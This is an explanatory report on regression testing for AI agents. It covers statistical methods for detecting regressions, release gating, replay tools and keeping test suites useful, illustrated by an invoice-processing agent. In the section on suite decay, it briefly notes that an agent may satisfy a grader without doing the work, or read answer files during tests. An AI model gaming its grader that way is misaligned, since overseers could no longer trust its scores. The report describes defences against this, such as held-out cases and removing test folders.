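Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 differed by more than that in the first round. Gemini passed 50 tasks that Opus failed and failed 45 that Opus passed, so they disagreed on 17% of the benchmark. Their totals differed by only five tasks, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.68. A company that switched between them could see almost no change in its pass rate but have failures on different requests.

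Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used many more runs to separate real changes from noise. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the pass rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

| Upgrade and type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
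|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

After each upgrade, the model answered some questions reliably better and others reliably worse. To check their method, Xu and Wu randomly reassigned the answers between the two models 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of these trials the method found no reliable changes. But Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, and the models answered single questions without tools. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many of a company's test cases an upgrade would affect.

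### False alarms across many cases

Testing every case separately can find hidden regressions, but it also creates false alarms. If a company tests 100 unchanged cases at the 5% level, it can expect up to five to look like regressions. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, reports 270 McNemar tests without correcting for multiple testing. At the 5% level, up to 13 or 14 would be expected to be significant even if nothing had changed.

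The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests, the smallest has to be at or below 0.05/100, the next at or below 0.05/99, and so on, until one misses its threshold. For IBM's 26 tasks, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.002, which takes at least seven runs of each version, even if a task goes from always failing to always passing.

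Xu and Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Holm–Bonferroni and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the cases reported. This is sensible when someone will read the failed runs anyway. Holm–Bonferroni suits a company that automatically blocks a release whenever the test detects a regression.

### The number of runs

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the drop the company wants to detect. If each attempt is independent and the company compares two overall pass rates, the number of attempts for each version is about

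n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates. The two z values set the error rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the drop, they are 1.645 and 1.282.

| Drop in pass rate | Attempts for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 65 |
| 90% to 80% | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 746 |
| 90% to 88% | 4,188 |

Pairing can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 85% because 9% of all cases passed with the old version but fail with the new one, and 4% do the reverse. A paired test would need about 440 cases instead of 746.

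Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that detecting a two-point change on their suite of 500 programming tasks takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a one-point change takes about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single coding task. Detecting a model upgrade on that task took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart on the same model took between 39 and 113.

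A company can't test every case this thoroughly, but its most critical cases may deserve many runs, because a small increase in failures is easy to miss. If a new version passes such a case 90% of the time, the company needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Margins and undecided results

A common release rule is to accept a new version unless it is significantly worse. This rule makes a release easier when there is less evidence, because a small or noisy test rarely finds a significant difference.

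Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The company accepts the new version only if the evidence rules out a drop larger than a set margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The company must set the margin before seeing the results, and it should be smaller where mistakes are more serious.

Suppose an agent's true pass rate falls from 90% to 70%, and the company tests each version 30 times with a margin of five points. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The common rule would accept the new version about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time, according to the calculation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* by Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026).

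With paired results, the company can calculate the uncertainty from the number of gains and losses. Suppose it runs 200 invoice cases, and the new version gains 6 and loses 8. The pass rate has fallen by one point, with a standard error of

√[(6 + 8) − (6 − 8)²/200] / 200 = 1.9 points.

Allowing 1.645 standard errors on either side gives a range from a drop of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.1. The verdict depends on the margin:

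- **Pass.** With a margin of five points, the whole range is acceptable.
- **Undecided.** With a margin of three points, the drop could be acceptable or too large, so the company needs more cases or should keep the old version.
- **Fail.** This would require the whole range to lie beyond the margin, for example a drop of between 6 and 12 points with a margin of five.

Correcting for multiple tests can make the common rule, which looks for significant harm, even more lenient. Zhang and colleagues simulated a new version that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 groups of cases, with a drop of 2.2 points against a margin of 2. After a correction for 32 tests, the common rule released this version 99.7% of the time. A rule that required proof of non-inferiority in every group released it 2.6% of the time. The second rule needs no correction because a version that is too much worse in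 one group must still pass the test in that group to be released.

Strict rules can also block good updates. In the same paper's experiment with models that recognise handwritten digits, the old version stayed in place every time because there wasn't enough data to prove the new one was acceptable. A company with a small suite may have to accept a wide margin or leave the decision to a person.

A company can also require a new version to be better by some margin. *TAME* (2026) tested this in a system that repeatedly edits its own prompt. Without a margin, the system accepted 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no improvement. In seven of ten runs, the prompt in use fell more than two points below an earlier one. With a margin of one standard error, no run fell that far, and the system reached nearly the same final score with a third as many edits.

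### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software that applies several of these methods. It can check an agent against a required pass rate. The agent passes if the entire 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the requirement and fails if the entire interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its attempts, the verdict depends on the number of attempts.

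| Attempts | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

AgentAssay can save attempts by using a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. The test starts a running score at zero. Each successful attempt subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failed attempt adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to +2.89.

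In the sequential test, an agent that never fails would pass after 20 attempts. By the paper's formulas, the test takes about 54 attempts on average whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, although Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 for 90% and 34 for 80%. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates needs about 100. The sequential test takes longest when the true pass rate is between 80% and 90%.

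The stopping limits have to be designed for repeated checking. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) explains why it isn't safe to keep checking an ordinary p-value and stop when it falls below the threshold. With five evenly spaced checks, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. With suitable limits, stopping early can save a worthwhile number of examples. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a sequential test of whether a new model was at least two points better used 63% as many examples as a fixed test.

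AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions is less convincing. It reports a regression only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. Bhardwaj states that with enough attempts, this rule will detect a true drop of exactly that minimum at least 90% of the time. But chance makes the observed drop smaller than the true one about half the time, so the rule would miss about half of these regressions. A company could reduce this problem by setting the minimum below the smallest drop it cares about.

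Bhardwaj measured the savings with four models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks.

| Method | Attempts per check | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | $0.287 | – |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 78% |
| Sequential test with behaviour comparison | 20.3 | $0.059 | 80% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 100% |

The agents passed every attempt in this experiment, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The sequential test always stopped after exactly 22 attempts because, with no failures, its settings alone determine when it stops. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more attempts, so the saving would be smaller.

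The behaviour comparison looks for changes in features such as which tools the agent uses and how long its answers are. Bhardwaj reports that it detected changes 86% of the time in one place and 79% in another. The comparison could be useful as an early warning, but a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a regression, since the agent may have found a shorter route to the right result.

The 100% saving can't apply to a test of a new version, because no recordings of that version exist yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the test needs new runs, although a company can reuse recordings of the old version. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation, so we don't yet know whether AgentAssay can catch a real drop in the pass rate.

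## How is a suite run each time the agent changes?

Suppose the company's agent in the invoice example now passes 93 of its 100 test cases. The vendor announces that it will retire the agent's model in three months, so the company proposes a new version with the successor model and the same prompt and tools. To find out whether the new version handles invoices as well as the current one, the company starts with quick checks that cost almost nothing, then runs the full suite, and finally lets the new version handle a small share of real invoices.

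### What sets off a run

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a "frozen regression suite" for fields such as healthcare. It is a compact, unchanging set of cases that covers the core workflows and past failures. The suite runs automatically when any of these things change:

- the model or its provider
- the prompt, or the method of finding relevant documents
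- the documents themselves, if the update is a major one

The suite applies the same checks to the old and new versions' answers, which don't have to match word for word, and looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data. The organisation then accepts the change or rolls it back, and keeps a record for auditors.

Zhou's example is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, but if an agent takes actions, a company also needs to run the suite when the agent's tools, permissions or business rules change. A rule change can alter the correct answers. If the invoice company raised its limit from 2% to 3% over the purchase order, the clerk could approve the $10,240 invoice, and an agent that still sent it to a supervisor should fail. The company has to update such cases before the run, or it will penalise the agent for following the new rule.

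Zhou suggests limiting the cost by matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider might require the full suite plus deliberate attacks on the system, while a small edit to the prompt might require only the relevant cases. But it is hard to know in advance which edits are small. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent before and after its developers revised its prompt, mainly the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of programming tasks it solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. Chance could explain much of this, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw unchanged coding agents vary by up to six points between runs. Even so, a company that ran only the cases about submission wouldn't have seen the drop.

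Zhou's framework is a reasonable design, but nobody has tested it across several organisations, and it doesn't specify how large a decline should stop a release.

Some changes happen without warning. By November 2023, OpenAI had twice updated the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" with no visible sign to developers who used that name. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested two dated releases of the model on labelling 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples.

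A company can avoid most silent updates by choosing a dated release where the vendor offers one. It should still run some cases on a schedule, because an outside data service or a search index can also change without notice. Vendors also retire dated releases. OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models in the study for retirement.

The best prompt can change when the model changes. On the same comments, a prompt with a detailed definition of toxicity did best on four of the five models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 points below the prompt with worked examples. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking prompts and models together. For the invoice company, an older prompt may work better than the current one on the successor model.

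### Quick checks and replays

A full run wastes money if the new version has an obvious fault. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman, two engineers at Google, recommend a small set of tests that each check one visible action. In their example, a user asks about the weather, and the test passes if the agent calls the search tool instead of answering from memory. They suggest starting with a recent mistake. Their example suite runs in less than five seconds.

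The invoice company has ten quick cases. In three of them, the new model records "SUPERVISOR" where the invoice system accepts only "SUP". The company finds and fixes the problem within minutes by adding the permitted codes to the tool's description. This creates another agent version, which passes all ten cases.

Even quick tests can pass or fail by chance when they call a real model. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change over a single failed run and prefer to track pass rates across batches of runs.

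A replay removes the randomness by using recorded replies. *Chronicle*, the tool for replaying recorded failures, comes with six incidents, including an oversized refund, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In another, a user wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool took the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000, worth about $190,000.

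To test a fix for the trade, a developer replays it as follows:

1. The agent receives the model's original reply, which contains the order for 1,000.
2. The new version of the trading tool, which has a limit on the value of a trade, processes that order.
3. The test passes if the tool refuses the order.

The test has to run the tool, because a simpler test that replays every reply, including the tool's, would return the original unsafe sale whether or not the developer had fixed the code. In all six incidents, this full replay failed both the faulty code and the fix, while the partial replay, which runs the tool, failed only the faulty code.

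Chronicle's developers also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The partial replays caught 51. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded input, so no test based on those recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests ignored, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. Replaying a recording is therefore a good way to stop the same accident from happening again, but it covers only one input. The company would need separate cases for trades just above and below the limit.

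The experiment used simulated model replies and agents with only three steps, so it shows that the replay mechanism works but not how well the tool handles a real agent's long, branching runs.

A replay is much less useful for the change the invoice company is making now. If the test uses the old model's recorded replies, it doesn't test the new model. If the new model runs live, it may do something the old one didn't. Suppose the old model looked up invoice 4471 and approved it, but the new one first searches for earlier invoices from the same supplier. The recording has no result for that search because the old model never ran it.

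*Chronicle* stops with an error if the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than in the original run. But it matches recorded replies to calls by tool name and call order, so a new model that looked up a different invoice could get the record for invoice 4471 and then act on the wrong data. To test a new model, the company needs working copies of its systems that can respond to any request, as in its ordinary test cases.

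### Meta's study of partial runs

The invoice company can run all 100 cases after every change, but larger suites can be too slow for that. At Meta, She and Lin studied an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its benchmark has 519 questions written by analysts, with automatic pass-or-fail grading, and one run takes about three hours. The study covers 574 runs over 52 days. That is about 11 runs, or 33 hours of testing, a day, so runs must often have overlapped.

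The researchers used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to design shorter tests. They then checked how closely each test would have estimated the full pass rate in the 287 later runs. They compared four ways of choosing questions.

**Random selection** draws a new sample of questions each time and reports the share that the agent passes.

**Caching** skips questions that the agent has almost always passed or almost always failed over the past seven days, on the assumption that the usual result still holds.

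**Difficulty-stratified selection** sorts the questions from easiest to hardest, divides them into consecutive groups, and takes the middle question from each group. A 200-question test uses 200 groups of two or three questions. Every run uses the same 200 selected questions.

**Adaptive selection** chooses each question according to how the agent did on the earlier ones, as some computerised exams do.

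The last two methods need an estimate of how difficult each question is. They get it from item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each question a difficulty, β, and each agent version an ability, θ. The probability that the agent passes the question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

An agent with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of passing a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The researchers estimated the difficulties from the earlier runs.

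Adaptive selection uses the formula to find the question whose result is hardest to predict, the one the agent has closest to a 50% chance of passing. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the agent's ability. It then uses the formula to predict the results of the remaining questions. For example, if an agent passes 150 of the 200 questions it answers, and the formula predicts 210 passes on the other 319, the estimated pass rate is 360 out of 519, or 69.4%.

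A more elaborate version models the agent as having several abilities instead of one. This helps when an agent gets better at one kind of question and worse at another. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Difficulty-stratified | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
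| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Caching did worse than random selection. When it ran 69% of the questions, its average error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of about the same size. It also has a serious weakness for regression testing, because it skips the questions the agent has most reliably answered correctly.

Adaptive selection has a milder form of the same problem. It tends to leave out questions that the agent is predicted to pass, but those predictions may be wrong if questions that were easy for earlier versions are hard for a new model.

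Meta deployed the difficulty-stratified tests, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, although adaptive selection with several abilities was the most accurate method. At 200 questions, the stratified tests were about 0.4 points less accurate, but they are simpler to operate. Their questions can run in parallel because none depends on an earlier answer, and developers know the workload in advance. Every version also answers the same questions, so a developer can see exactly which results changed.

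The stratified test also needed few runs to set up. With difficulties estimated from 14 runs on one day, the average error at 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with all four weeks of data. The same questions worked nearly as well on five other families of agents at Meta, with an average error of 1.47 points.

Accurate score estimates can still put versions in the wrong order. In one of those families, the estimates from 200 questions were off by only 1.67 points on average, but their ranking of 51 runs had a correlation of 0.51 with the full benchmark's ranking. This may be because the runs had very similar scores, which is common when developers compare one small change with the next.

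She and Lin recommend re-estimating the difficulties after a substantial change to the model, prompt, tools or surrounding software, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also recommend running the full benchmark from time to time to check the estimate. By that standard, the invoice company's new model calls for a full run.

The study measured how well short tests estimate the full score, not how many regressions they miss. A short test can estimate the score well and still miss a regression. Suppose five of the 519 questions concern one monthly report, and an update makes the agent fail all five. The full pass rate falls by 0.96 points, which is less than the average error of even the best method at 200 questions. If the fixed test contains none of the five, developers won't see the failure until the next full run, and they could overlook it even then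 if they read only the total.

### Comparison by slices

Ma and colleagues proposed testing for regressions in slices, which are groups of related test cases, such as all the invoices without a purchase order. A test fails when the score for a slice falls by more than a set amount. They found that individual results changed too often to treat each change as a separate alarm. Across their model updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. An overall average, however, hides where the changes are.

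In one update, accuracy on the online comments rose from 86.1% to 93.8%, but the new model mislabelled 1.8% of the comments that the old model had labelled correctly. Such regressions can be concentrated in the cases that matter most. On a separate set of 174 discussions among programmers, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation team could have seen a small change in average accuracy while the model missed much more abuse.

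The average was a particularly poor guide for the online comments because 959 of the 1,000 were non-toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have caught none of the toxic ones but still scored 95.9%, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated attempts, so a company that watched only borderline cases would miss many regressions. Consistent answers from the old version therefore don't justify leaving a case out of the next run.

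These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the task was a simple choice between two labels. Muse and colleagues studied slices with a more recent coding agent on 500 real software problems. Their method, CASPER, finds the slices automatically. It extracts ten features from the agent's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edits the same file. A search algorithm then groups cases in which the old version behaved similarly and had mostly the same result.

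The table shows the agent's overall success before and after four changes, and how many slices did worse.

| Change | Before | After | Slices that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Revised format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |

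Three of the four changes improved the total while some slices declined. The new command format raised overall success by almost 25 points, but a fifth of the slices did worse.

The number of real regressions is probably smaller. Most slices have 5 to 19 cases, and a single extra failure was enough to count a slice as worse. CASPER also groups together cases that the old version passed, including some it passed by luck. If the unchanged agent ran again, some of those cases would fail and their slices would appear to have regressed.

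CASPER is mainly meant to save time. It runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version, then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed, so that developers can examine the most suspicious first. The researchers scored each ranking by how early the regressed slices appeared in it. CASPER's rankings scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order, with the smallest gain when it ran only one case per slice.

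A company should expect less than this, because for each comparison the researchers reported the best of 12 set-ups, chosen using the same results. For the Claude upgrade with three cases per slice, the best set-up scored 0.52, the average was 0.44 and the worst was 0.37, while a random order scored 0.41.

Most companies can start with slices they already understand. The invoice company compares the current and new versions of the agent on each of its four types of invoice.

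| Type of invoice | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2% of the order | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| More than 2% over | 20 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| No purchase order | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Duplicate | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Total | 93 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Expected cost of errors per 1,000 invoices | $9,193 | $18,333 |

The totals are identical, but the expected cost of errors doubles because the new version approves more duplicates. If five duplicate cases changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way, the paired test described earlier gives p = 0.06. The company therefore reruns the 20 duplicate cases four times on both versions. The same five cases fail every time with the new version and pass with the old one, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

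The logs show that the new model missed these duplicates because it looks for an earlier invoice with the same number, and these suppliers had sent the bill again under a new number. The company adds an instruction to compare the order, date and amount as well. Because this changes the agent again, the company has to rerun the full suite. The new version passes 19 of the 20 duplicates and keeps its gains elsewhere.

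### Which failures block a release

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests contain tasks the agent still struggles with, so their pass rate should start low. Regression tests contain tasks the agent already does well, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. Once the agent consistently passes a group of capability cases, they can move to the regression suite.

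The distinction also helps a company decide what a failure should do.

| Kind of case | Example | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Costly or forbidden action | Paying a duplicate | Blocks the release until someone has investigated |
| Routine work that the current version does well | Approving an invoice within the limit | Blocks the release if the drop exceeds a set margin |
| Work the agent can't yet do reliably | Invoices in foreign currencies | Informs the developers |
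| Matters of style | Clarity of the note to the supervisor | Informs the developers |

Zhou recommends deciding in advance which results block a release, which call for further review and which count as an incident. Chance failures would stop almost every new version if every case could block a release, but if no case could, developers could explain away each failure when a deadline was close. The framework also calls for clear responsibilities, such as having people outside the development team review the results.

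A new version can pass the same cases and still be slower, more expensive or more prone to errors. Anthropic suggests using the fixed set of tasks to track response time, token use, cost per task and error rates. The invoice company could also set limits on these, so that it would notice if a new version cost three times as much to run before putting it into use.

### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

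A version that passes the suite has only handled cases the company thought to include. For high-risk uses, Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new version works on real requests but nobody acts on its output. For a week, the invoice company has the new version recommend a decision on every invoice while the current version does the work. Clerks then examine the invoices on which the two disagree.

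In a shadow deployment, the new version mustn't send emails or change records, so the company doesn't see how it would respond to a supplier's reply or a failed payment. The company also misses invoices that both versions get wrong in the same way, unless clerks check some of the invoices on which the versions agree.

The company then gives the new version 5% of the invoices, having decided beforehand what would end the trial. For example, it will stop the trial if the new version pays a duplicate or sends more than 12% of invoices to a supervisor (the usual figure is about 7%). Duplicates are so rare that a trial of 200 invoices could easily contain none, so the suite's 20 duplicates test that risk much better.

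If it has enough traffic, the company can also run an A/B test, splitting invoices between the two versions at random and comparing the outcomes. Anthropic warns that such a test can take days or weeks to give a clear result.

After the full release, the company watches for signs of trouble. Zhou lists user feedback, the rate of refusals, changes in the mix of requests, and regular reruns of selected tests on the live system. These signals rarely show whether a particular decision was right, because real invoices don't come with known correct answers. So Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of the agent's logs every week. A clerk at the invoice company could reprocess a few randomly chosen invoices without seeing the agent's decisions.

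If a new version goes wrong, the company should be able to return to the previous one quickly. To do this, it needs to keep the old prompt, tool descriptions and settings together, since the old model may not work properly with the new instructions. Rolling back doesn't undo mistakes the new version has already made, so the company also needs a record of which version handled each invoice to find and correct them.

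In this case, the company can roll back only until the vendor retires the old model, so it should finish the limited release well before then. If the new version isn't ready in time, clerks may have to process some of the invoices themselves.

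## How does a suite lose its value, and how is it kept useful?

The invoice company's agent now passes 98 of its 100 test cases. In a year, it may pass all 100 without being any better at handling invoices. Developers may have tuned it to those cases, or it may have found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work. The company's rules may also have changed, making some expected answers wrong.

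### Tuning to visible cases

Developers fix the failures they can see. IBM, for example, wrote policies to correct failures on its own 26 test tasks. A 2025 competition on industrial maintenance shows why success on visible tasks may not carry over to other tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and that every entry used the same model. Teams in the planning track improved how an agent breaks a request into steps, and teams in the execution track improved how it carries out a fixed plan.

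Teams could test their agents repeatedly on 11 visible tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about other types of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average score, visible tasks | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average score, hidden tasks | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the visible ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, but the average score fell by 11.3 points. In execution, the visible ranking apparently didn't predict the hidden one, though 13 teams are too few to conclude much. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation between the two execution rankings.

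Tuning is only one possible reason for the drop in planning. The hidden tasks may have been harder, and choosing each team's best visible result also inflates the visible average. If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 11 tasks, it will pass 5.5 on average, but the best of ten independent attempts will average about 8. On new tasks of the same difficulty, the agent will still average 5.5. A company that tries ten prompts and reports only the highest score inflates its result in the same way.

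The official ranking gave visible tasks twice the weight of hidden ones. Smart Maintenance Crew, the overall winner, scored the equivalent of 8 out of 11 on the visible execution tasks and 5 out of 11 on the hidden ones. BlueCube and Entropians each scored 5 on the visible tasks and 7 on the hidden ones, but their official execution scores were about 11 points lower than the winner's.

The remedy is held-out cases. At the invoice company, someone outside the development team could keep 50 extra cases, run them only before a release and report just the totals. If the visible score has risen from 90% to 98% over several releases while the held-out score has stayed near 88%, the developers are probably fitting the agent to the visible cases.

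Held-out cases lose some of their independence each time developers use the results to change the agent. If developers need to see a held-out case to fix a failure, the company should move that case to the visible suite and add a recent invoice to the held-out set in its place.

### Leaked test cases

Test cases can also end up in the agent's prompt. Princeton's HAL project tested models on τ-bench's airline tasks using a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt includes worked examples, from the benchmark's code repository. Kapoor et al. discovered that the example file contained items from the test set only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. Princeton removed the agent's results on 8 December 2025, according to the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

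Kapoor et al. found the leak by using software to analyse the agents' logs. The scores alone would not have exposed it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compares the archived results with those from another harness on the 41 tasks that use the database. Five of the nine models scored higher with the leaked examples and four scored lower. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 51% with the leaked examples and 29% in the other harness, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%.

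A company could easily make the same mistake by taking its test cases and prompt examples from one clerk's log. It should split the log between the two before anyone uses it and keep related invoices, such as an invoice and its duplicate, in the same part. It can also search the agent's prompt, memory and reference documents for invoice numbers from the suite.

Agents that can read files may also find the answers while they work. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* shows a script that deletes the test folder from a coding agent's working copy before each run. The checks run from a separate location.

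### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every case it could reasonably pass. Anthropic points out that a suite at 100% can still detect regressions but can no longer show improvement. IBM's recruitment suite reached this point when CUGA passed all 45 tasks.

An agent can also get a perfect score and still make errors in use. One that fails 3% of similar requests has about a 5% chance of passing 100 cases in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). If a new version cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a suite of that size would probably not show the difference.

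Saturation can hide larger improvements too. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests used single-step coding problems. The model's gains were on longer, more complex work, so Qodo built new tests to measure them.

A suite can stop distinguishing between agents long before their scores reach 100%. In the maintenance competition, the 20 planning teams had only eight different visible scores, and the best was 72.73%.

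Before adding harder cases, the company should check that the remaining failures are real. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

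The company can then decide what to do with each part of the suite.

| What the company finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The agent passes every case of one type, but clerks still correct its work on that type | Add cases based on the corrections |
| Two candidate versions both pass everything | Add harder cases that could separate them |
| The company wants the agent to take on new work, such as foreign-currency invoices | Add a separate set of cases for that work |
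| Two cases test the same rule and always give the same result | Retire one |
| The work no longer exists, or nobody can settle the right answer | Retire the case |

A long run of passes isn't enough reason to retire a costly case such as a duplicate, because a new model could still fail it. The company can save money by running some ordinary, low-cost cases less often.

### Changes in rules and grading

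If the company raises the clerk's limit from 2% to 3% on 1 July 2026, the test case for the $10,240 invoice needs two answers, one for before that date and one for that date onward.

| Rule in force | Expected result for the $10,240 invoice |
|---|---|
| Until 30 June 2026: up to 2% over | Send to the supervisor |
| From 1 July 2026: up to 3% over | Approve |

The company keeps the old answer so it can explain earlier scores and check decisions made before the change. For new tests, it uses the current answer and puts the new rule in the agent's instructions.

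It must also rerun the current agent whenever the suite changes. Suppose the current version scored 98 on the old suite, and a candidate scores 96 on the revised one. If the current version scores only 94 on the revised suite, the candidate is two cases ahead, though it would look worse if compared with the old score of 98.

Revising a suite's pass rules can change a ranking even when the agents' work stays the same. A release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, revised the pass rules for 14 of its 50 airline tasks without changing the airline's policy or database. Liu applied the new rules to 800 stored runs, and 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

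A change of harness can also stop the grader from running. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. Princeton's general-purpose agent often ended conversations without triggering it, so about half its runs went ungraded and counted as failures. When Liu graded them, the agent's score on the 41 database tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with an agent built for the benchmark. A company that switched harnesses could mistake this kind of error for a serious regression.

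Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the grader scored and recording the version of the grading code and test data with each score. After regrading old runs, the company should list every verdict that changed and investigate any sudden drop in scores. In one of Liu's tests, the regrading program rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores for four sets of telecom runs fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program reported them as ordinary results.

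Someone has to be responsible for this upkeep. At Anthropic, it worked best to have a dedicated team maintain the testing software while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the cases. At the invoice company, whoever changes the payment policy should tell the suite's owner before the change takes effect.

### Simulated customers and systems

Many suites use a language model to play the customer. To test how realistic this is, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the tasks with 31 simulated customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The agent used GPT-5.2 throughout.

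The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the tasks easier than people did. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour made the tasks harder, but the researchers think this was because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

Simulated customers tended to be polite, cooperative and quick to provide every detail. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated one gives a full name, email address and order number.

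Simulated customers also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench runs. The most common mistake had almost no effect on the agent's score, so a company wouldn't notice it from the pass rate.

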